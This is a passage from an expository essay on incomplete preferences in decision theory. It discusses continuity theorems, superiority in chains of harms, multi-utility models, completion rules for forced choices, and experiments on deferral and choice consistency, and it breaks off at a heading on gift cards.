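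The weakest part of the argument for completeness is the claim that continuity is harmless. Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, note that no finite number of observations can falsify continuity, and that economists therefore often treat it as a purely technical assumption. They quote Schmeidler's warning that assumptions made only to allow the use of mathematical tools may have very restrictive consequences. A person who can't say whether an improvement of 1.5 or 1.7 would settle the choice has no reason to care how a theorist classifies an improvement of exactly 1.6, so it would be odd if that classification proved that the person could compare the original jobs.

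Karni (2011), in *Continuity, completeness and the definition of weak preferences*, avoids the theorem by defining "at least as good as" differently, so that incomplete preferences can keep all the continuity properties of complete ones. This approach starts from strict preference. It allows X to be at least as good as Y, and Y not to be at least as good as X, without X being strictly preferred. In the stricter version of the job example, A plus 1.6 could then count as at least as good as B but not yet better. The edge no longer breaks either condition, but the new definition doesn't help the person choose.

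### Where the theorem applies

Schmeidler's theorem assumes that the options form a connected space. In a finite list of options, every set is both open and closed, so any preferences satisfy the continuity conditions. Someone who can't choose between five job offers therefore violates none of them. If the person also has preferences over gambles on those offers, the space of gambles is connected and Dubra's theorem applies.

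Khan and Uyanık study the relationship between connectedness and the properties of preferences in both directions. Their work implies a converse to Schmeidler's theorem, that a space must be connected if all non-trivial preferences on it that meet Schmeidler's conditions are complete. Giarlotta and Watson show that the preferences can supply a suitable notion of which options are close together, so the theorist does not have to specify one in advance.

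*Connected Incomplete Preferences* (Gorno and Rivello, 2020) examines what structure preferences have when the "at least as good" sets are closed but some options may be incomparable. It considers the largest sets of options within which a person can compare every pair. If each of these sets is connected, then whenever the person prefers one option to another, there is a third option ranked strictly between them.

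Multi-utility preferences do not always have this property, even when every utility function is continuous. In one of Gorno and Rivello's examples, the options are the numbers from −1 to 1, and the two continuous functions are *u*(*x*) = 1 − *x*² and *v*(*x*) = *x* − *x*². The person prefers 1 to −1 because *u* is 0 at both, while *v* is 0 at 1 and −2 at −1. But *u* is higher at every number between them, so the person does not prefer 1 to any of those numbers. Therefore no option is both worse than 1 and better than −1, even though the options include every number between them.

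This can't happen when each function assigns a lottery its average utility. If a person prefers *p* to *q*, an equal chance of each is worse than *p* and better than *q*. Gorno and Rivello prove that the lottery preferences in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem always have connected sets of comparable options. A person with such preferences may be unable to compare many pairs of lotteries, but there is still a gradual path between any two that they can compare.

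### Chains of small steps

Most people would say that torturing one person for fifty years is worse than putting a speck of dust in the eye of each of any number of people. But a long chain of harms, each only slightly milder than the one before, connects the torture to the dust speck. At every step, it seems worse for a vast number of people to suffer the milder harm than for one person to suffer the more severe one. If this is true throughout the chain, transitivity implies that enough dust specks are worse than the torture.

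The philosopher Larry Temkin developed a version that compares possible versions of one very long life. Henrik Andersson examines it in a chapter of *Value Incommensurability* (2022), edited by Andersson and Herlitz. The first life contains two years of excruciating torture, the second four years of almost equally intense torture, and the third eight years of something slightly milder still. The last life contains one extra mosquito bite a month. Each life seems better than the next, yet the last seems better than the first. Temkin concludes that "better than" is not transitive.

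People who want to keep transitivity must reject one of the steps. *Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2015) shows what this involves if preferences are complete. It uses "strong superiority" for what Griffin called "trumping", where any amount of one good is better than any amount of another. It uses "weak superiority" for what he called "discontinuity", where enough of one good is better than any amount of another. Derek Parfit, for example, thought that a century of ecstasy would be better than an endless life whose only pleasures were muzak and potatoes.

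Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the first good in a chain is weakly superior to the last, then some good in the chain must be weakly superior to the next one. If none were, then for any amount of one good, some amount of the next would be at least as good. By transitivity, for any amount of the first good, some amount of the last would be at least as good, which contradicts the assumption that the first is weakly superior to the last.

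This break can be mild. Suppose there are seven goods, and *n* units of a good are worth *cn*/(*n* + 1), where the ceiling *c* is 10 for the first good, 9 for the second, and so on down to 4 for the seventh. One unit of the first good is worth 5, which is more than any amount of the seventh. Yet each good is only weakly superior to the next. For example, ten units of the first are worth about 9.1, which is more than any amount of the second, but one unit of the first is worth less than two of the second. A single ranking can therefore spread the change along the whole chain, with no jump in utility.

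The example works because extra units of each good matter less and less. Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, assumes that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good always makes the whole at least as good as before, and shows that weak superiority between the ends of a chain then always requires strong superiority between two neighbours. In the example, this assumption would make two units of the second good an acceptable replacement for each unit of the first. Twenty units of the second would then be at least as good as ten of the first, so the first would not be even weakly superior.

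Diminishing returns are a plausible way to avoid a sharp break for pleasures within one life. They are less plausible for harms to separate people, because one person's pain is no milder when many others are also suffering. Someone who gives preventing torture strict priority over preventing dust specks therefore has to accept a sharp break somewhere in the chain, where one case of a harm is worse than any number of cases of an almost indistinguishable harm.

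### Defending a sharp break

Andersson argues that a difference in degree can lead to a difference in kind, because small changes sometimes have large effects. For some people, for example, a pinch of cilantro ruins a good dinner. Temkin replies that two neighbouring pains are far more similar to each other than either is to the pains at the ends of the chain, so the usual trade-off between intensity and duration should apply to them. Andersson answers that two pains can be very similar and still differ in kind.

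The answer is fair, but a defender of the break still needs a reason to put it in one place rather than another. A natural choice is the point beyond which a victim never recovers. However, people differ in how much they can bear, so a slightly milder harm might still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing permanent damage. Someone who gives strict priority to reducing the expected number of people with permanent damage would then consider 1,001 cases of the milder harm worse than one case of certain permanent damage. The two harms can therefore be traded off, and the break moves down the chain to the first harm with no chance of permanent damage.

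### Spreading the break over a zone

The proof that some neighbour must be superior relies on completeness. If a given amount of one good is not better than every amount of the next, completeness implies that some amount of the next is at least as good. Without completeness, the two amounts might instead be incomparable. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call the assumption "problematic" in *Millian Superiorities* (2005) and say they make it for simplicity.

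A multi-utility model can keep a person's preferences transitive without a sharp break. Suppose there are ten harms, from torture (harm 1) to a dust speck (harm 10), and a person prefers one option to another only when three complete rankings agree. Each ranking treats one case of a harm as equal to ten cases of the next, except at one break, where a single case of the worse harm is worse than any number of cases of the milder one. This break comes after harm 4 in the first ranking, harm 5 in the second and harm 6 in the third.

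| Comparison | Break after harm 4 | Break after harm 5 | Break after harm 6 | Person's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harm 4 or a million of harm 5 | Harm 4 is worse | The million are worse | The million are worse | Incomparable |
| One harm 5 or a million of harm 6 | The million are worse | Harm 5 is worse | The million are worse | Incomparable |
| One harm 6 or a million of harm 7 | The million are worse | The million are worse | Harm 6 is worse | Incomparable |
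| One harm 4 or a million of harm 7 | Harm 4 is worse | Harm 4 is worse | Harm 4 is worse | Harm 4 is worse |

No harm in this chain outweighs every possible number of the next harm, but harm 4 outweighs any number of harm 7, and torture outweighs any number of dust specks. The person therefore doesn't need to find a single step where one harm outweighs any number of the next. The example also combines the two models, since the person has several rankings and each contains a strict priority.

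The drawback is that some options remain incomparable however far one side changes. One case of harm 4 is incomparable with a million cases of harm 5, and also with a billion or a trillion. In the choice between the two jobs, by contrast, an improvement of 1.6 was enough to settle the matter. Ordinary incomparability, which a large enough change removes, could not block the argument. For example, if the rankings agreed that 21 cases of each harm were always worse than one case of the harm before it, about 794 billion dust specks would be worse than the torture. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, call the stronger kind "radical incommensurability" and regard it as a significant drawback.

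Andersson prefers to explain the zone by vagueness. In this part of the chain, it may be indeterminate whether a longer but slightly milder pain is worse, just as it is indeterminate whether some piles of sand are heaps. This explanation keeps transitivity and needs no relation beyond the familiar ones.

The three rankings in the table can also illustrate this view, as three reasonable ways of making "worse" precise. On a common account of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true on all of them. It is then true that some harm outweighs any number of the next, because every ranking has a break, but this is not true of any particular harm. In the multi-utility model, no harm outweighs every number of the next. Handfield and Rabinowicz argue that vagueness has a similar drawback to incomparability, because the indeterminacy must also be radical. Both accounts leave the comparison unsettled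 at the same three steps, so hesitation at those steps would not show which is correct.

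## What each model predicts when a choice is forced

People who hesitate often have to choose eventually, and their choice may distinguish the models better than their hesitation does. Suppose the offers of job A and job B both expire tonight, and the person's weights on meaning run from 0.3 to 0.7. Some of those weights favour A and others favour B, so the utility functions alone do not determine which job the person takes. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) complain that orthodox decision theory gives such a person no advice and simply counts them as irrational. To predict the choice, we also need a completion rule.

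### Completion rules

The least demanding rule is to pick any undominated option, meaning one that is not worse than any other option on offer. Between A and B, the person may take either job for any reason. If A plus 0.5 is also available, they won't take the original A, but they may take A plus 0.5 or B. In the introduction to *Economics without Preferences* (2025), the economist Michael Mandler notes that this rule makes single decisions easier, because more options qualify as best.

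The rule is riskier over a series of decisions. Someone who swaps freely between incomparable jobs could go from A plus 0.5 to B and then to A, and end up with less meaning and less security than at the start. Mandler recommends keeping what you have unless you are offered something you prefer. A person in either job would then stay until the other improved by 1.6.

This rule also affects how much people demand or give up in a trade. Suppose an employer offers to change the balance of someone's job. To give up a point of meaning, the employee needs enough extra security to make up for it at every weight, and at a weight of 0.7 that takes 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 points. To gain a point of meaning, the same employee would give up at most 0.3/0.7, or about 0.4 points of security, because the weight could be as low as 0.3. Economists call this the gap between willingness to accept and willingness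 to pay, and many explain it by saying that losses hurt more than equal gains please. Mandler explains it by the employee accepting a change only if it is an improvement on the utility function least favourable to it, which requires no asymmetry between losses and gains. An experimenter who had found the range of weights from choices between jobs could therefore predict both amounts.

A more cautious person might compare worst cases, a rule Mandler also discusses. At their least favourable weights, job A is worth 4.5 and job B is worth 4.9, so this person takes B. If A improves by 0.5, its worst case rises to 5 and the person takes A. The worst case of any job is 0.7 times its lower score plus 0.3 times its higher one, which is an ordinary utility function with a kink where the two scores are equal. Someone who always chose this way would appear to have complete preferences.

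The same is true of someone who picks a weight arbitrarily and sticks to it. *Choices without preferences* (2025) splits the theory of rational choice into a theory of preference and a theory of "implementation", which covers how to act on preferences with gaps. It defends both conservative policies, such as keeping what you have, and "coherently arbitrary" ones. Under a coherently arbitrary policy, a person might settle on a weight of 0.6 for no particular reason, take job A, and then act as if 0.6 had always been their weight. *Completing incomplete preferences* (Qiu, 2016) models people who try to fill the gaps in their preferences.

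A person could also draw a new weight at random for each choice, perhaps because meaning seems more important on some days than on others.

Another possibility is to treat the functions at the two ends of the range as negotiators. The mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get if the other side made the choice. If they take job A with probability *p*, the gains are 1.6*p* for the side that favours A and 1.6(1 − *p*) for the side that favours B. The product is largest when *p* is one half, so they toss a fair coin. Improving A by *x* changes the gains to (1.6 + *x*)*p* and (1.6 − *x*)(1 − *p*), but the product is still largest at one half until *x* reaches 1.6, when neither side objects to A. Other bargaining rules give different results. For example, negotiators who maximised the sum of their gains would take A after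 any improvement, however small.

Finally, a person can apply several criteria in sequence. *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2004) studies the "rational shortlist method", in which one criterion removes some of the options and a second picks from the rest. Someone might first remove any job that is worse than another at every weight, and then take the most meaningful job left. This person always takes A over B, even after B improves by 1.5.

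Choosing from a shortlist can produce a cycle. Suppose a person removes any job that trails another by more than 2 points of security, then takes the most meaningful one left. The three jobs that formed a cycle for someone who ignored small differences in security also form one for this person when offered in pairs. Offered all three at once, this person takes job 2, which is in the middle on both values.

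The order of the criteria can also be random, as in the psychologist Amos Tversky's model of elimination by aspects, which Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) analyse in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*. The person picks a desirable feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, rejects every option that lacks it, and repeats this with the remaining options. Suppose the only features are scores of at least 5 for meaning and for security, and they are equally important. The person then chooses A half the time. Improving A by 0.5 doesn't change this because A gains no new feature, but once the improvement reaches 2, A has both features and the person always chooses it.

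### How often the person takes each job

A person who draws a weight at random chooses A plus *x* over B whenever the weight is above 0.5 − *x*/8. If all weights from 0.3 to 0.7 are equally likely, they choose A 50% of the time when *x* is 0 and about 66% of the time when *x* is 0.5. But a person who has one definite weight and doesn't know it should choose the improved A every time.

The main alternative is a single utility function with equal weights and random error. With standard logistic noise, the probability of choosing A plus *x* over B is 1/(1 + e^−*x*^), which is 50% when *x* is 0 and 62% when *x* is 0.5. An experimenter would need well over a thousand choices to tell 62% from 66% reliably. Even that many would not be enough if the amount of noise were unknown, because reducing the noise by about a quarter raises the 62% to 66%.

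Offering A plus 0.5 against the original A distinguishes the models much better. The improvement is worth 0.5 at every weight, so a person who draws weights always takes the improved job. With independent noise on each option, the person takes it only 62% of the time and otherwise takes the original, which is worse in both respects.

Correlated noise can remove this difference. If the same noise affects both versions of job A, it cancels out when the person compares them. Drawing a weight *w* has the same effect as adding 5(*w* − 0.5) to the average utility of either version of A and subtracting 3(*w* − 0.5) from the average utility of B. The choices can therefore be evidence against independent noise, but they can't show whether the person has many utility functions or a single one with correlated noise.

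A person with the bonus of 5 for a security score of at least 5 always chooses B until A improves by 2, and then always chooses A. The jump is still large with logistic noise: A's share of choices is about 1% after an improvement of 0.5, 5% just below an improvement of 2, and 88% at 2.

The table shows how often each kind of person takes the improved version of A.

| How the person chooses | A against B | A plus 0.5 against B | A plus 1.6 against B | A plus 0.5 against A |
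|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any undominated job | Any share | Any share | 100% | 100% |
| Keeps what they have, starting in the second job named | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Compares worst cases | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Draws a weight from 0.3 to 0.7 | 50% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Nash bargaining with a coin | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Shortlist, then most meaning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Elimination by aspects | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
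| Equal weights with independent logistic noise | 50% | 62% | 83% | 62% |
| Bonus or strict priority for security | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The people in the first six rows all have weights that run from 0.3 to 0.7, but they range from never choosing A over B to always choosing it. A single forced choice is therefore very weak evidence about whether someone has several utility functions.

### A compromise that some people never choose

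Adding a third job distinguishes between some of these people. Suppose job E scores 5.9 for meaning and 4.9 for security. It is not the best of the three at any weight. It comes closest at 0.5, where it is worth 5.4 and the other two are each worth 5.5. But neither A nor B is better than E at every weight, because E beats A at 0.3 and beats B at 0.7.

A person who draws a weight and follows it therefore never takes E, although it is undominated. With the usual extension of logistic noise to three options, a person with equal weights takes E about 31% of the time. Someone who compares worst cases always takes it. The two negotiators would prefer a coin toss between A and B. If they had no coin, they would agree on E, because A or B would give one side no gain.

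Ok and Tserenjigmid use a similar example to show that choosing with a random utility function can differ from choosing at random among undominated options. They also prove that the two are equivalent exactly when, for any option that every function ranks below something, there is one rival that all the functions rank above it. Job E fails this condition, because A is better than E at some weights and B is better at the others.

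A preference for compromises is some evidence that a person weighs several values at once instead of following whichever one comes to mind. Similarly, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) suggest in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* that a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left-right scale may be trying to balance two opposed aims in every election.

### Choices that go in a circle

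People who keep what they have can make choices that look irrational. Someone in job B turns down A plus 0.5. If the same person had started in job A, they would have turned down B but accepted A plus 0.5. If we treat each choice as a preference, this person prefers B to A plus 0.5, A plus 0.5 to A, and A to B, which is a cycle.

Mandler argues that this is not irrational, a claim he also defends in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005). The person makes only one judgement about the three jobs, that A plus 0.5 is better than A, and they never swap a job for one they consider worse. The cycle appears only because an observer counts staying put as a preference. The habit even protects the person, since it stops them from swapping A plus 0.5 for B and then B for A.

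The argument depends on the distinction between mental preferences, which are a person's judgements about what is better for them, and behavioural preferences, which are inferred from forced choices. Mandler thinks self-interest requires mental preferences to be transitive but doesn't require them to be complete. Behavioural preferences are complete, but self-interest doesn't require them to be transitive. Defending transitivity by appealing to judgements and completeness by appealing to choices therefore doesn't show that any one set of preferences must have both properties.

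A defender of complete preferences could reply that keeping job B is a different option from moving to job B, and may be better, so the person could have a different complete ranking for each starting job. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (2004), Mandler objects that this treats one person as a set of distinct agents. Many claims about the person's preferences then become impossible to test, and no one can say whether a move made the person better off. A single incomplete ranking explains the same choices without these problems.

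However, a person with complete preferences who dislikes moving would also turn down many offers. Suppose they weigh the two values equally and changing employers lowers their utility by 1 point. They would stay in A when offered B, and stay in B when offered A plus 0.5. We could distinguish the two kinds of people by offering someone in A a job at a different employer worth A plus 0.5. A person with incomplete preferences who doesn't mind moving would accept. The person who dislikes moving would decline, because the gain of 0.5 is less than the 1 point they would lose by changing employers.

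### Telling indecision from indifference

In another of Mandler's examples, Jamie and Pat are choosing a film, and each says they are indifferent and tells the other to choose. Exact indifference should be very rare, because in the standard model almost any small change to one of the options would create a preference. Yet people often say they are indifferent, so Mandler concludes that they are usually unable to rank the options. This is a good reason to expect that Jamie and Pat can't rank the films, but it does not rule out that they are indifferent.

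Eliaz and Ok use a person's other choices to test whether two options are equally good. Equally good options should be interchangeable whenever the person compares either of them with a third. Suppose someone sometimes chooses A over B and sometimes B over A. If they always choose A plus 0.5 over A, but only sometimes choose A plus 0.5 over B, then A and B are not interchangeable. Ok and Tserenjigmid apply the idea to repeated choices and give an example with the same pattern.

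As with the plain pie in the dessert example, the person stops accepting A once the improved version is on offer, but still accepts B. The standard axiom of revealed preference does not allow this. It requires an option to be accepted if it is acceptable when offered with any one of the currently acceptable jobs. A is acceptable when offered with B, so the person should still accept A. Eliaz and Ok's weaker axiom requires this only if A is acceptable when offered with each of the currently acceptable jobs. A is never acceptable when A plus 0.5 is on offer, so the person can reject it.

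*What Kind of Preference Maximization Does the Weak Axiom of Revealed Non-inferiority Characterize?* (Lombardi, 2007) shows that the weaker axiom still requires people never to accept a dominated option, and to reject an option only if it is worse than something they accept. Someone who never takes the compromise job E breaks the second requirement, because neither A nor B dominates E.

The method works only if some third option compares differently with A than with B. If A and B were the only jobs in the world, Eliaz and Ok's definition would count them as equally good. The method also depends on whether a person would ever choose an option, and if choices contain independent noise, everyone occasionally chooses every option. Someone who takes one option over another 99% of the time would then count as indifferent, although Ok and Tserenjigmid think it more plausible that this person has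 a real preference and sometimes makes a mistake.

### Improvements on both sides, coin tosses and delays

The two-sided improvement test is also less decisive when people choose at random. No single ranking allows a person to choose B over A plus 0.5 and also A over B plus 0.5, but a person who draws a new weight for each choice makes both choices about 12% of the time. With independent logistic noise and equal weights, this happens about 14% of the time. A person who draws one weight and keeps it for the whole experiment never makes both choices. Someone who keeps what they have always makes both if the experimenter starts them with B for the first choice and A for the second.

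Testing whether people would pay for a coin toss would be more informative. For anyone who maximises a single expected utility, a toss between A and B is worth the average of the two jobs, which is never more than the better one. Indifferent people have no reason to pay either, because they don't care which option they get, as Gerasimou notes, citing Eric Danan. But a person who compares worst cases may gain from the toss. The toss is worth 5.3 at a weight of 0.3 and 5.7 at 0.7, so its worst case is 5.3, compared with 4.9 for job B. This person would accept a loss of up to 0.4 points on both scores to toss the coin. People who pick any undominated job have no such reason to pay, so refusing to pay would not show that someone's preferences were complete.

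If deferral is allowed, someone who waits for a job that is better at every weight will defer until the improvement reaches 1.6. Someone who is uncertain about their weight will stop deferring earlier, once further thought is no longer worth the effort. None of the preference models predicts how long a choice takes, so predicting response times requires also assuming that conflict or uncertainty slows people down.

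| | Several functions that must agree | Jump or strict priority | One noisy or uncertain function | No common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving each job in turn | Neither improvement creates a preference until it reaches 1.6 | B wins until A reaches the threshold | Noisy: shares change gradually. Uncertain: any improvement decides a forced choice | No change until the order on some value changes |
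| Repeating the choice | The same under a fixed rule; varies if the person draws weights | The same | Varies if there is fresh noise each time | May vary with current goals |
| Cycles | Possible, for example when keeping what one has | None | Only by accident | Possible when counting wins |
| Deferral | Until one job is better at every weight | None, if the scores are clear | Until more thought is not worth the effort | While several values matter at once |
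| Paying for a coin toss | Yes, if comparing worst cases | No | No | Depends on the rule |
| Response time | Slow until one job is better at every weight | Fast, except when a score is hard to place near the threshold | Gradually faster as the lead grows | Slow when several values matter, fast when one does |

### Whether several functions can fit anything

With so many completion rules available, a theorist might be able to explain any choice. Kalai and colleagues discuss an old example in which a diner chooses chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but chooses steak when frog's legs are also on the menu. Explaining both choices takes two rankings, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. This explanation is plausible because frog's legs may suggest a good kitchen, which makes the steak a safer choice. But if every menu could have its own ranking, the same method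 would explain any set of choices.

Kalai and colleagues prove that for *N* options, *N* − 1 rankings are always enough to fit one choice from every possible menu:

1. Take an option, *b*, that the person does not choose from the full menu.
2. For each other option, write a ranking that puts that option first and *b* second. This gives *N* − 1 rankings.
3. If the person chooses something other than *b* from a menu, the ranking with that option first explains the choice.
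4. If the person chooses *b*, the menu cannot be the full one, so at least one option is missing. The ranking that puts the missing option first has *b* as its best available option.

Two rankings can therefore explain any set of choices among the three jobs A, B and E. Kalai and colleagues also prove that as the number of options *N* grows, the share of possible choice patterns that fewer than *N* − 1 rankings can explain shrinks towards zero. For 20 options, their formula puts that share below 1 in 500. So if two or three rankings explain a person's choices among 20 jobs, those choices have a regularity that almost no arbitrary pattern would have.

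The number of rankings is still a crude measure, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake is following a simple rule, but with 16 slices this method needs four rankings to explain it. If there were 100 possible candidates, it would need more than 40 rankings to explain a voter who always picks the median of an odd number of candidates. The method applies only one ranking to each menu, so it can't represent a balance between two aims.

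The multi-utility model has a worse problem if the completion rule is to pick any undominated option, because two functions can then fit every possible choice, however many options there are. If the second function ranks the options in the reverse order of the first, no option is better than another on both, so the person may choose anything. Keeping the number of functions small is therefore not enough to make the model testable.

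The theorist must also specify the functions and the rule. In the job example, every function ranks a job higher if it improves in both respects, so the model predicts that nobody will choose A over A plus 0.5. If the weights run from 0.3 to 0.7, it predicts that an improvement of 1.6 is needed to settle the choice. If a person uses the shortlist rule and chooses the same job from two separate menus, it predicts that they will also choose that job when the menus are combined. People's actual choices could contradict any of these predictions.

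Mandler makes a similar reply in *The Rationality of Choice* (2025), a chapter of the same book. He argues that one set of judgements has to explain everything a person chooses over time, whereas behavioural economists who allow a new preference at every decision risk a theory that nothing could refute. The reply succeeds only if the theorist commits to a completion rule before seeing the choices. A theorist who can decide afterwards whether the person was keeping what they had or drawing weights has most of the same freedom to fit the theory to any choice.

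*A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues, 2020) represents a shopper as several "selves" whose preferences are combined, for example by majority vote, in a way that permits cycles of three or more options but no direct reversals between two. Suppose a shopper spends £6 on six apples when two melons would have cost £4. The price of a melon then rises to £3, and the shopper spends £6 on two melons, although six apples still cost £6. No group of selves combined in this way can produce this reversal. Someone who keeps what they already have can choose A over B from one starting point and B over A from another, so the two rules produce different patterns in the data.

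A single choice reveals only one acceptable option, so researchers also have to allow for others they don't see. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025) provide tests for this situation in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* and use them to compare complete and incomplete preferences on data from three existing experiments.

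## Experiments on forced and optional choice

Because a forced choice can hide the lack of a preference, some experimenters let people wait or select several options at once.

### Waiting when two options are good

In *Choice under Conflict* (1992), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked people to imagine passing a shop with a one-day sale of CD players. One group could buy a popular Sony for $99 or wait until they knew more about the models, and 34% chose to wait. For a second group, the shop also offered a top-of-the-line Aiwa for $169. In that group 46% waited, and the rest split equally between the two players. For a third group, the second player was an inferior Aiwa at $105, and only 24% waited.

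Adding a good player made more people wait. The usual random utility model can't explain this if waiting has a fixed utility of its own, because a new option can then only take choices away from the existing options, including waiting. A single complete ranking with a jump can't explain it either, because it gives people no reason to hesitate. A multi-utility model can explain it if people wait unless all their utility functions rank the same option first, since the functions might rank the cheap Sony and the better Aiwa differently but all put the Sony above the inferior Aiwa. However, someone with one uncertain utility function would behave the same way. The question described waiting as a way to learn more, which would help such a person when either player might turn out to be the better buy but not when one is plainly worse.

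The inferior Aiwa resembles a decoy, an option that is worse than one of its rivals but not worse than another. Suppose someone choosing between job A (8 for meaning, 3 for security) and job B (4 and 7) is also offered job F (7 and 2). Nobody should take F, because A is better in both respects, but F beats B on meaning. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that adding a decoy like F makes people more likely to choose the option that beats it in both respects, even though the decoy seems irrelevant to the choice.

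A person who draws a weight at random still takes A half the time when F is available, and someone with a strict priority for security still takes B. But adding F affects the choice of a person who adds up ranks. Without F, A and B tie, since each comes first on one value and second on the other. With F, A wins because it is first on meaning and second on security, while B is first on security but last on meaning. The decoy effect therefore favours the view that people have no common scale and compare options by rank. A multi-utility model is consistent with the effect if people pick any undominated job, but it doesn't predict the effect without a further rule, such as choosing the job that is easier to justify.

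The decoy effect may also depend on how experimenters describe the options. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found it mainly when the descriptions were numerical, and rarely when people saw pictures. Numbers make it easy to notice that one option beats another, so experiments with decoys may be better evidence of how people read tables than of how they value careers.

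### Paying to put off a choice

The people in the CD study gave up nothing by waiting, but Costa-Gomes and colleagues used real goods and charged for deferral. Their subjects at the University of St Andrews chose between five headsets that had similar prices but were hard to compare. Some were basic models from well-known brands, while the only wireless one came from a less familiar brand. Everyone saw all 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to pick a headset from each menu, and the other could instead select "I'm not choosing now".

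At the end, the experimenters drew one menu at random for each person, reminded them of their earlier decision and asked for a final choice. One person in four then won the headset they had chosen. In the first experiment, winners started with £7 and lost £1 if they had deferred on that menu, or £4 if they had picked one headset and then switched to another. In the second, they started with £8 and lost 50p for deferring or £6 for switching.

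About a third of the people who were free to defer did so at least once, and this group deferred on nearly half of their menus. One person chose headset *v* over two others and headset *z* over the same two, but deferred whenever *v* and *z* appeared together. Thomas Schelling had similar trouble choosing between two encyclopedias.

The experimenters compared two models of these decisions. In the first, the person maximises a utility function and never defers. In the second, the person has incomplete preferences, chooses only if one option is at least as good as every other on the menu, and otherwise defers. Of the 54 people who deferred, the second model fitted 81% better than the first did, and fitted 30% perfectly. This comparison favours the second model, because every deferral counts as a mistake under the first. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that deferral alone can't show that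 someone's preferences are incomplete.

A person with complete preferences might also defer as a form of insurance. In the first experiment, deferring cost £1 and switching later cost £4, so anyone who thought they had more than a 1 in 4 chance of switching would save money on average by deferring. People also knew that they could try the headsets before making their final choice, so they had good reason to expect to change their minds. The second experiment removed that opportunity, and people deferred about as often as before, which suggests that they were not simply paying for information. But the second experiment also made deferring cheaper and switching more expensive, so a 1 in 12 chance of switching was enough to justify deferring. These changes could have offset the loss of information.

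The expected cost of deferring was also less than a penny, because people paid the charge only if that menu came up and they won. Some people might accept that cost just to avoid reading the descriptions again. In the first experiment, 58 of the 147 people who were free to defer did so on at least one extra menu that contained a single headset. Incomparability can't explain these deferrals, because there was nothing to compare. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left these people out of their main analysis.

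### Whether deferral removes the hard choices

Forced choices were less consistent than choices people could defer. A person reverses a choice if they pick headset A from one menu and headset B from another, when both menus contain both headsets. The *Supplement to "Choice, deferral, and consistency"* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) repeats the analysis with the people who deferred when offered a single headset or seemed to choose at random.

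| | Forced to choose | Free to defer |
|---|---|---|
| People with no reversals, main analysis | 57% of 128 | 71% of 154 |
| People with no reversals, without these exclusions | 56% of 130 | 72% of 215 |
| Average number of choices to drop for perfect consistency, main analysis | 0.88 | 0.65 |

The difference in the first row would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the treatments had the same effect (p = 0.018). In the second row, p = 0.003.

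People who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. To allow for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people who choose at random from the same menus as each real subject. Almost none of the simulated people avoided reversals when they had to choose from all 26 menus, but about 10% avoided them when they could skip the menus on which real people deferred. Subtracting these rates from those of the real subjects leaves 57% for the forced group and 61% for the group that could defer, so the gap shrinks from 14 percentage points to about 4.

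Even this correction adjusts only for the number of choices, not their difficulty, because difficulty makes no difference to someone who chooses at random. Suppose everyone has a single noisy utility function and makes most of their mistakes between headsets of similar value. If they defer on those menus, their remaining choices will be more consistent, even though no two headsets are incomparable. The result suggests that forced choices on hard menus are partly arbitrary, but it doesn't show whether the headsets are incomparable or nearly equal in value.

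Grouping subjects by their answers to a questionnaire on indecisiveness helps a little, because the groups don't depend on whether subjects actually deferred. In the most indecisive third, 47% of those forced to choose had no reversals, compared with 78% of those free to defer. In the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. Forcing a choice therefore seems to matter mainly for people who describe themselves as indecisive, as one would expect if they were picking headsets without a preference. But these people may instead have complete preferences that they find hard to work out. Subjects also answered the questionnaire after the experiment, and the experiment might have affected how decisive they felt.

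Practice reduced the inconsistency. In the forced group, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, though participants received no new information. Leaving out every participant's first five choices reduces the difference between the groups from 14 points to 8. These results are consistent with people discovering an existing utility function, or forming a preference during the experiment and then sticking to it. They fit less well with the idea that people have a permanent gap in their preferences and fill it afresh each time they choose.

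Deferral was no more common on large menus than on small ones, which counts against the idea that too many options overwhelmed people. The multi-utility model doesn't clearly predict how menu size affects deferral, because the effect depends on which headsets a person can't compare. Someone who can't compare their two favourites would defer on 1 of the 10 pairs and also on the full menu of five, while someone who can't compare their two least favourites would defer only on that pair.

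A third experiment, with gambles, found no clear effect of forcing. People chose between pairs of lotteries, drawn from six with average prizes of about €20. One lottery, for example, gave a 70% chance of €19, a 20% chance of €33 and a 10% chance of €1. In the forced group, 21% of the 100 people avoided choosing in a circle, compared with 27% of the 150 who could defer, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). Choosing at random from every pair would avoid circles about 2% of the time, so most of the subjects' choices were not random, but they were far less consistent than the choices between headsets.

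Within the group free to defer, 38% of those who deferred avoided circular choices, compared with 20% of those who didn't. As Costa-Gomes and colleagues warn, this difference isn't an effect of the treatment, because people chose for themselves whether to defer. Those who deferred also had fewer pairs on which they could make a mistake.

### Selecting more than one gift card

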